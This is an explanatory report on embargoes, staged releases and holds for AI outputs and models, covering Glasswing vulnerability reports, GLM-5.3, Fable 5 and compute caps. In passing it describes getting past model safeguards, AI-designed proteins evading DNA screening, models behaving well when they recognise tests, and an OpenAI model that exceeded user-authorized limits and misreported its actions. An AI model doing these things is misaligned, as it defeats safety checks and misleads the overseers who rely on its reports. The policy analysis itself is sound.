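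The finished program is much easier to contain than the AI that wrote it. Mythos 5 tried one approach after another until something worked, but 2,000 lines of ordinary code can do only what is already in them. That advantage disappears if the program can call an AI model or download more code, so the engineers should check for both before the first test run.

### Outputs that a machine can check completely

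Formal mathematical proofs are the clearest case of an output whose correctness a computer can verify. They are written in a language precise enough for a program, called the checker, to confirm that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. Proof assistants such as Lean keep the checker small so experts can examine it closely.

If the checker works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms and holds in every case it covers, including cases no tester would think of. The AI's motives don't matter, because a proof with a false step fails the check however well the AI disguised the step.

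The same method works for some properties of programs. The drug company could ask for a proof that each score depends only on the structure of the molecule. That would exclude any false score that depends on the date or the country, without trying 730 billion combinations. The company could also ask for a proof that the program always finishes and writes to no file except its table of results.

The checker can't confirm that people chose the right statement to prove. Suppose the company asks for a proof that the program returns a list of compounds in order of their scores. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and so does one that leaves out an entire family of compounds. The company would have to add that every compound appears exactly once. A theorem may also rest on assumptions that contradict one another. Anything can be proved from such assumptions, so the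 proof would pass the check without showing that the program is correct.

Somebody therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. These might fill one page, while the proof, which nobody needs to read, might run to thousands of lines. The company should choose the statement before the AI starts work, because an AI that wrote both the statement and the proof could pick a statement that sounds stronger than it is.

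Many requirements can't be stated precisely. Nobody can write down an exact mathematical definition of liver damage, so no proof can show that the scores are right for real livers. A proof about a program also holds only if the computer runs the code as the language's rules describe, which a faulty processor or compiler could prevent.

If the statement is sound, a proof hardly needs to be held. Checking it often takes minutes, and waiting another month would not make anyone more confident in the result. It is worth running a second, independently written checker in case the first has a bug, and looking at which axioms the proof uses. The company should run these checks in a sandbox, because a proof file can contain commands that run while the proof assistant processes it. A longer hold makes sense mainly when a correct result is itself dangerous. For example, if a proof shows that a widely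 used cipher is weak, people need time to replace the cipher before the proof is released.

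## Do defenders use the time that embargoes and staged releases give them?

When an AI's output is accurate but dangerous in the wrong hands, holding it back protects people only if defenders build defences in the meantime. If an AI finds a security flaw in a popular web browser, for example, the browser's developers have to hear about it early and fix it before an attacker finds it too. Embargoes on single findings and staged releases of whole models are meant to give defenders that time.

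### How a vulnerability embargo works

Someone who finds a security flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers and gives them a deadline, commonly 90 days. The maintainers confirm the flaw, write a patch and send it to users. The finder then publishes the details, which lets other programmers learn from the mistake. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder normally publishes anyway.

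The threat of publication gives maintainers a reason to act. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Before AI found flaws in large numbers, vendors mostly used the time. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, reported 376 flaws under a 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. By early 2022, vendors had fixed 351, or 93%. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Most of these vendors were large companies with paid security staff.

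An embargo also depends on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that someone else independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. For flaws in Android phones, the figure reached 20% within 90 days. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) found a lower rate, about 6% a year, for a private collection of attack tools, perhaps because those flaws are unusually obscure. Neither estimate could include attackers who found a flaw and told nobody.

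### Thousands of reports from AI models

AI has made finding software flaws much faster than fixing them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, which make their code public and are often maintained by volunteers. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in that ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

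That figure probably makes the maintainers look slower than they are. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts patched flaws whether or not the maintainers answered the report. The dashboard lists 629 patches for 5,087 reports, or about 12%, up from 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%, in an earlier version that Openwall (2026) quoted in May. More than half of the reports in the November ledger entered it after early September, and many of those may not yet have reached a 90-day deadline.

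Other programs have done better:

| Program | Flaws reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| KIberschutz | 120 | about 96 | 80% |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Anthropic's dashboard, November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Anthropic's ledger, November 2026 | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

KIberschutz, a small AI-assisted project that Cornelißen helps run, double-checks each finding and shows how to reproduce it before a maintainer sees it. Trail of Bits, a security company, writes fixes as well as reports, and another 213 of its fixes were waiting for maintainers to accept them. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Project Zero's vendors had longer to act and some of the Trail of Bits reports turned out not to be flaws. Still, maintainers seem to fix more when they receive fewer reports and each one needs less work.

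Checking reports of flaws takes up much of the time. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. In October, it began sending unreviewed reports to open-source projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to check them themselves. Of 34 published reports on curl, a program for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

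The severity ratings in the reports give maintainers limited help in deciding which flaws to fix first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. curl's maintainers couldn't keep up with reports, so since October 26 they have accepted those of low and medium severity only in public, which ends the embargo for those flaws.

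VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found known attacks on only two. The embargo may have helped keep that number low, but attackers don't exploit most flaws anyway. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. This may explain the company's harsh tone, but its individual figures match Anthropic's.

### Shorter deadlines and faster attackers

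AI also makes it more likely that someone else will find a flaw during the embargo. In Anthropic's ledger, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Between early September and early November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Some of these may be repeat reports from Anthropic's own models, so the rise may overstate rediscovery. But Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common, because other models can increasingly find the same flaws.

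Anthropic has responded by shortening its embargoes. Under *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), maintainers will have 30 days to fix a serious flaw and 45 days to fix any other, down from 90, for reports they receive on or after January 1, 2027. Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. It will agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run power stations, and will keep its seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using.

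A shorter deadline might be reasonable if AI speeds up rediscovery. Suppose a flaw has a 20% chance of rediscovery within 90 days, as for Android in 2017, and AI triples the rate at which people find such flaws. The chance of rediscovery within 90 days then rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). Cutting the embargo to 30 days brings it back to 20%.

A shorter deadline could pass before a flaw is fixed, and publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to every attacker. Project Zero's vendors took 52 days on average to fix a flaw, so many of them would have missed a 30-day limit. Anthropic expects AI to speed up repairs too. It includes a patch with its reports where it can, and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports. If volunteers still can't keep up, shorter deadlines will expose more unfixed flaws. The first test will come soon, because Anthropic has given maintainers 30 more days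 to fix serious flaws that are already past the old deadline before it publishes them.

Open-source maintainers often put a fix into their public code before users receive the update, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. Each attack required only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop. The embargo on such a flaw effectively ends when the fix becomes public, even if the finder has set a later date. Maintainers can close most of the gap between the public fix and the update by keeping the fix private until the update is ready to ship.

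### Proving that a secret finding exists

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge a company's claim that it has found thousands of flaws. A published hash can help. It is the same kind of fingerprint that annawang proposes that companies file for their models.

The finder writes a report d, picks a long random string r, and publishes only the hash H(r, d). Once the patch is out, the finder publishes r and d, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to produce a different report with the same hash, so the finder must have had this one when they published the hash.

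The random string r prevents an attacker from guessing the report's contents. A short report might state only the program, the faulty function and the type of flaw. If there were ten million plausible combinations, an attacker could hash them all within seconds and see which one matched. With 256 random bits added, the attacker would also have to guess r, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

A hash doesn't prove that the report is correct. A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of 1,000 guesses and later reveal only the five that turned out to be right. Outsiders should therefore count how many of a finder's hashes remain unexplained long after the deadline.

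### A flaw in the mathematics

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their most serious finding so far (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, gave no hash, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

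An ordinary embargo ends with a patch, but these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and cannot be patched, so everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them. The US standards agency NIST has already published post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, that rest on different mathematics the findings don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to these standards several years from now, but will instead do so in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

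The announcement can't fully warn defenders without also helping attackers. It names no algorithm, so a bank can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Government notices have added to the uncertainty. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies said on December 2 that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. Meanwhile, attackers now know that a search for weaknesses can succeed, which helps them decide whether to start one.

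Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, so a third might too. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories aren't alone in doing this research. They are restricting access to the findings and strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help people develop similar attacks. These measures give defenders time, but they can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. An attacker who recorded encrypted traffic last year can read it once a method becomes available, even if the sender has since changed systems.

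It is too early to know how well defenders will use the time. The two companies can order their engineers to change systems, but an old payment terminal or medical device may need new hardware.

### Proteins that get past DNA screening

Biologists have tried a similar embargo, and its result is better documented. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, such as toxins, producing more than 70,000 variants that had altered sequences but might still work like the originals. Many of these variants got past the screening software.

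The researchers privately alerted the software's developers and worked with them on patches before publishing. The patched software flagged about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the variants would have been dangerous.

The paper was published in October 2025, but a nonprofit called IBBIS still controls access to the sequences and some of the code, which the researchers sorted into tiers by how much harm they could do. Applicants have to identify themselves and explain why they want the material, and reviewers decide whether to grant access. An approved screening company can therefore test its software on the real variants without the researchers releasing them to everyone. The material can be declassified later if it stops being sensitive.

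This embargo had advantages that the one on cryptography lacks. A few developers could protect many DNA suppliers at once, and the researchers could give those developers the exact sequences their screening had missed. The protection doesn't reach suppliers that skip screening. Some of the design tools are also public, so a skilled attacker could produce new variants without seeing these, though with more work.

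### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest:

| Date in 2019 | Size in parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
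| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI used the intervals between GPT-2 releases to study the model's effects, partly with researchers at four other institutions. One group surveyed how credible people found GPT-2's text, and another tested whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the largest model's writing. In November, it reported that people found GPT-2's output convincing and that others could adapt the model for misuse, but that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It then released the full model.

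In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science graduates, released a model the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay therefore allowed time for research and a detector, but for its last three months anyone could download a similar model. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether the delay helped, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

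### Mythos and the head start for defenders

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the danger of cyberattacks. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to catch up, so it gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing to let them repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

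*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the first organizations with access to the model, about 50 of them, had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. It is much harder to tell how many they fixed, because the ledger covers only the flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds and patches a flaw in its own product, the ledger does not include the repair. Large companies with security teams may have done far better than the ledger shows, but no public count can confirm this.

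The head start lasted about five months. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and first gave it to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). By early September, anyone could download its weights. In 410 attempts to build a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, according to an Anthropic comparison described in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Fasano and colleagues' tests.

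A wave of attacks did not follow immediately. By October 6, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Later that month, critical flaws came to light so quickly that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize, but he also thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like a sign that the system was working. Repairs made during the head start may have prevented some harm, but nobody has measured how much. Measuring it would be difficult without knowing which of the repaired flaws attackers would have found.

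Anthropic has continued to widen access in steps. In October, it merged Glasswing with another program to create three levels of access for defenders (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*). Experts quoted in the article still saw fixing bugs as the bottleneck. Delaying model releases further would not remove that bottleneck unless somebody also gave maintainers more help.

### Two interrupted releases

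Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public on June 9, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. It had safeguards that passed some dangerous requests to a weaker model. Within days, the US government intervened and Fable went offline. Officials objected that people could get around the safeguards by giving the model some code and asking it to fix the security problems. The fixes would show an attacker where the original code was weak.

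The government wanted Anthropic to close this loophole before Fable returned. Critics replied that no company could do so without making the model much worse at programming, because writing secure code requires recognizing insecure code. They also argued that older public models could find the same weaknesses, in which case the hold kept little from attackers. The hold also cut off defenders, including programmers who wanted to repair their own code.

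Fable was available again by the end of the summer, when Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) listed its price. No public evidence shows that anyone became better protected while Fable was offline. Unlike Glasswing, the interruption included no plan for defenders to use the time.

In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model after its tests raised concerns about whether the model stayed within the limits users had authorized and accurately reported what it had done. The delay was meant to give OpenAI time to repair the model, so the outcome depended on OpenAI rather than on defenders elsewhere. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices, and warned that training the model to pass the tests it had failed might not fix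 the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported the halt but noted that the public information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

### When the head start runs out

Holding back a dangerous finding or model protects people only until someone else has an equivalent. When a company holds back a model, defenders get a head start of at most the length of the hold or the time attackers need to get an equally capable model, whichever is shorter. If attackers need five months, holding the model for a year gives defenders no more of a head start than holding it for five months.

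L also shrinks as more groups work on the same discovery, because only the first to succeed matters. If six laboratories work independently, each with a constant chance of success that gives it an average wait of three years, the first will succeed in six months on average.

For models, the usual measure is how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. Estimates of the lag depend on what they compare:

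| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Mozilla | Length of task that a model can complete, September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure for how far open models trail closed ones in general ability. In early December, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on November 4, and it grows each day until a better open model comes out. Several leading open models were two to six months behind at launch.

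Open models seem to trail further in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at more than half a year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In a newer AISI comparison on three simulated networks, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi matched a closed model from June, five months before Kimi's weights became public. AISI judges that the gap has broadly held.

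All these estimates start from the closed model's public release, but a company may have had the model for months before that. Its private lead is then longer than the table shows, and this gap between insiders and the public is what worries Lifland. A longer hold may postpone the day an open model catches up if rivals would have trained their models on the closed model's answers, but not if they are working independently.

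Anthropic and OpenAI have about seven months to meet their own mid-2027 deadline for the cryptographic weaknesses. Open models usually match a newly released closed model in less time than that, but unreleased models found these weaknesses, so an open equivalent may take longer. These estimates would not include a foreign laboratory with an equally capable private model, which could find the same weaknesses without telling anyone.

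## What waiting costs and how long a hold should last

A hold protects people from harmful outputs while it lasts, but it also keeps them from using harmless ones. If 2 of every 100 of the drug company's programs are harmful, holding them all delays 98 good programs to guard against 2 bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much is lost with each day of delay and how quickly somebody finds the bad programs.

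### Who pays for the delay

The most obvious drawback of a hold is that benefits arrive late. If a report identifies a compound that becomes a good medicine, a month's hold means the company loses a month of sales and patients, who usually have no say in the decision, lose a month of treatment.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out this cost for the largest possible case, a hold on superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom supposes that it would raise the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, launching it immediately gives a life expectancy of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

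These limits compare an immediate launch with no launch, so they don't rule out a short wait. They also count only people alive now. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but notes that very long delays can be best if future people count and waiting lowers the risk of extinction. Interests differ even among people alive now, since someone who is 80 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds.

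Some answers lose their value when they are held back. A forecast of Friday's profit is worthless on Saturday, but a list of compounds that don't harm the liver may be useful for years. Delaying a security fix is worse because it leaves systems vulnerable, so some package tools exempt these fixes from their waiting period for new releases.

A hold may also let a competitor get ahead. The drug company, for example, could lose a patent by a week. In AI development, the usual worry is that the United States would lose its lead to China if it slowed down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. A short delay leaves that advantage in place, and the advantage should matter more as AI does more of the research. Parrack says the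 argument could fail if, for instance, China pooled its computing power and American companies couldn't, or if export controls broke down. The AI Futures Project adds that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal, though this applies only to rivals who copy.

Held outputs also pile up. If the AI writes five reports a week and the company holds each one for 23 days, about 16 reports are waiting at any time, and the checkers have to divide their attention among them. If the company instead released a whole season's reports on one date, the chemists would get more than they could read carefully.

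For whole models, the corresponding worry is a sudden jump in capability. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that a policy restricting the computing power used for training would be followed by rapid progress only if the policy ended suddenly and developers could largely catch up to where they would have been. Holding each model for its own period seems less likely to cause a jump than a pause that ends for everyone on the same day, because the models still come into use one after another.

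Finally, the longer a hold lasts, the more reasons people find for making an exception. Some reasons are good, such as the emergencies in which annawang would let an auditor release a model early, but other exceptions do harm. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. Conversely, he warns that a pause meant to be brief could last so long that it amounts to a permanent ban that nobody formally chose.

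### A simple model with invented numbers

A small calculation can show how these costs trade off against safety. Suppose an output is harmful with probability p, and releasing a harmful output would cause a loss L. Checkers can detect only a share s of harms, however long they look. They find a detectable harm at a daily rate λ, so the chance that they still haven't found it after t days is e^(−λt). If they find it, the company discards the output and avoids the loss. Waiting costs c a day.

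The expected total cost of a hold of t days is

C(t) = ct + pL · [(1 − s) + s · e^(−λt)]

The first term grows with time, and the second shrinks as checkers find harms. One more day of waiting costs c and reduces the expected loss by about λspL · e^(−λt). The company should keep waiting until the two are equal:

λspL · e^(−λt) = c

Solving for t gives the best length for the hold:

t* = (1/λ) · ln(λspL/c)

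This holds when λspL is greater than c. Otherwise even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best hold is zero.

For the drug company's 2,000-line program, suppose p is 0.02, L is $50 million, λ is 0.1 and c is $10,000. These numbers are invented, and different ones would change how long the hold should last. With these values, the engineers have roughly a 10% chance each day of finding a detectable harm, and the expected loss from releasing the program immediately is $1 million.

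| | Every harm is detectable (s = 1) | Half of harms are detectable (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best hold | 23 days | 16 days |
| Cost of waiting | $230,000 | $161,000 |
| Remaining expected loss | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | $330,000 | $761,000 |

The program in the last column is more dangerous after checking, but its best hold is a week shorter. Of the $600,000 in expected loss that remains, $500,000 comes from harms that checking would never find. Extending the hold from 16 days to 60 would cost another $439,000 and reduce the expected loss by less than $100,000.

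Reducing undetectable harm therefore requires something other than a longer hold. The engineers could keep the program in its sandbox permanently and give the chemists only a table of scores. If that prevented four-fifths of the undetectable harm, it would save $400,000, the same as the cost of 40 days of waiting. The company could also decide not to use the program. If the program would be worth $500,000 on the first day, it is worth using after a 23-day hold when every harm is detectable, but not when only half are.

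The best hold is longest when checking is neither very fast nor very slow. With s = 1, it is about 5 days if λ is 1, 37 days if λ is 0.03, and zero if λ is 0.01. Fast checkers need little time, so the hold can be short, but very slow ones find too little to justify any wait. Bostrom's much larger model of when to launch superintelligence has the same pattern, with the longest delays when safety improves at an intermediate to slow rate.

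Hiring more checkers can be a better investment than waiting longer. If a second team doubled λ to 0.2, the best hold would fall to 15 days and the total cost to $200,000. That team would be worth up to $130,000 to the company.

The length of the hold also depends on whose losses count. If the company would bear only $10 million of the $50 million loss and ignored the rest, it would hold the program for 7 days instead of 23. Companies may also hold frontier models too briefly, since they bear only part of the harm from releasing or using one too early. The formula gives no hold at all once waiting costs $100,000 a day, so a manager who wants the program today has a reason to exaggerate that cost, and someone else should estimate it.

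The hardest number to know is s. The engineers could plant faults in copies of the program and record how many their colleagues find, and when. This would give estimates of both s and λ for faults like the planted ones, but a misaligned AI might hide its faults better.

### What should end the hold

The formula produces a release date, which is easy to verify but doesn't depend on how much testing has been done. The company would release the program on day 23 even if its engineers had never opened it.

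Even a hold with a fixed end date needs some enforcement when a company is holding back a model. Filing a hash, as annawang proposes, proves when the hold began but not that nobody used the model during it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that enforcing nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research requires auditors to verify how a company uses its computing power. Without that verification, the company could run the held model on machines that nobody monitors.

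If a hold ends when the system passes a check, its length can depend on what people find. Bostrom models this by having developers test a system each time their work has reduced its risk by another 20%. A system with a risk r of causing a catastrophe fails each test with probability r. The best policy in this model is to launch soon after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, which a fixed delay doesn't allow.

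These tests are much better at identifying terrible systems than at separating fairly safe ones from moderately dangerous ones. If the risk were the same in every test, a system with an 80% risk would have about a 0.03% chance of passing five in a row, compared with 33% for a system with a 20% risk and 59% for one with a 10% risk.

Checks can also be gamed. A company that wants to release a model may choose easy tests, and the model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

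Shutting the AI down adds almost no wait, but the chemists then can't ask it what page 12 means. They could ask a new run of the same model, but that would bring back the live conversation that the shutdown had ruled out. The company can reduce this problem by asking the AI at the start for the data behind each score and for answers to the questions its chemists are likely to have. This should work for a report on liver damage, but it would work badly for a project in which each question depends on the last answer.

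Holding outputs until a newer system replaces the old one doesn't guarantee a better check. If a developer releases a new model every few weeks, the hold could end with a successor that is no better at finding faults, and perhaps before anyone has used it to check the held outputs.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule avoids this by setting a minimum age. The drug company could instead require a successor with a specific ability, such as finding 18 of 20 faults planted in similar programs. It might then wait a long time, because nobody can promise when such a model will exist.

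Combining conditions makes up for some of their weaknesses. The drug company could halt the AI before anyone reads the report, hold the program for at least 16 days, and release it only after it passes a check. The company could also set a deadline for releasing or deleting the program. This would prevent the hold from becoming a ban through neglect, though checkers may feel pressure to approve the program as the deadline nears.

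### What a waiting period does to AI research

The AI companies' waiting periods apply to a whole model but block only one use, research on better models. Gould and Bostock tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI that helps with research speeds up the arrival of better AI. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days.

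In the model, the company continues its research during the wait with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. Suppose the new system makes research three times as fast as it would be without AI, and the older one 2.5 times as fast. In 60 days, the company then does 150 days' worth of unaided research instead of 180. With the new system, it can make up the 30-day difference in ten days, so a single 60-day wait delays its research by only ten days.

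The total delay can still exceed 60 days because every new model has to wait. Slower research also delays the next model, and so delays that model's help with research. By these figures, each of the first 14 days of waiting adds about 2.6 days of delay, and each of the next 46 adds about 1.9.

Häggström's estimate of the total delay from 14-day waits is higher, at 84 days (6 × 14). It assumes that six more generations of models separate the present from an AI that nobody can stop, and that all progress stops during each wait. Häggström meant these assumptions to be generous and still found the result absurdly small. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half as large, mainly because they assume that progress continues during the waits.

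Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time, whether or not it would be enough.

Lifland's estimates are similar. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the postponement, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

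This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Lifland helps run the project whose model Gould and Bostock used. Lifland also describes the estimates as medians of wide distributions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows how much can depend on one assumption. In its variant of the AI Futures model, researchers need the judgment to find small experiments whose results hold up at a larger scale and to tell whether a better score reflects a more useful AI.

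If AI improves equally fast at both, it surpasses top experts in June 2027. If it improves one-sixth as fast at the second, which is harder to measure, it surpasses them in February 2029. This 20-month difference is about five times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait.

At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 21 million people, or roughly 0.26% of the world's population, would die during a 126-day delay. Assuming that superintelligence would have saved all of them strongly favors the case against waiting. Even then, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.26 percentage points. A four-month delay might plausibly do that, but only if people used it for serious safety work.

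### Limiting computing power instead

Governments could also slow AI research by limiting the computing power it uses. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares three rules. A compute cap limits the percentage of a company's computing power that may go to research on more capable AI. A deployment lag, such as the nine-month rule, allows AI research only with models that have reached a set age, or with newer models that are no more capable. A freeze bars any model above a set level of capability from doing AI research.

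elifland and romeo judge caps to be about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. A cap slows research immediately because the company has fewer chips for experiments. A lag matters most later, once progress is fast. Leaving politics aside, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze to get both the immediate slowdown and the longer-term benefits. If one were much easier to pass into law, they would push for that one.

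In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. To illustrate a somewhat looser limit, they describe a company that cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its computing power. The company raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%.

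| Measure | Estimate by | What it delays | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining postponement | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% compute cap | Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The measures differ greatly in strictness, so the table doesn't show that caps are better in general. Larsen and Dean also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a more durable policy.

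Customers gain computing power under this plan, but they could instead give it up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If extra safety work takes computing power from capability research, better AI arrives later and customers wait longer for its benefits. If it takes computing power from customers, they get less service now, but better AI isn't delayed. Taking it from customers does less harm when they stand to gain a lot from finishing the transition to more advanced AI. Otherwise, taking it from capability research does less harm.

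In Gan's main example, moving computing power from customers to safety work early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Adding cuts to capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, so they aren't forecasts. But the extra safety work reduces the risk without a longer wait, like the second team of checkers at the drug company. If the starting risk really were 75%, the chance of catastrophe would still be about half under the best rule Gan tested, which would be a reason to allow much longer delays than the model's regulator does.
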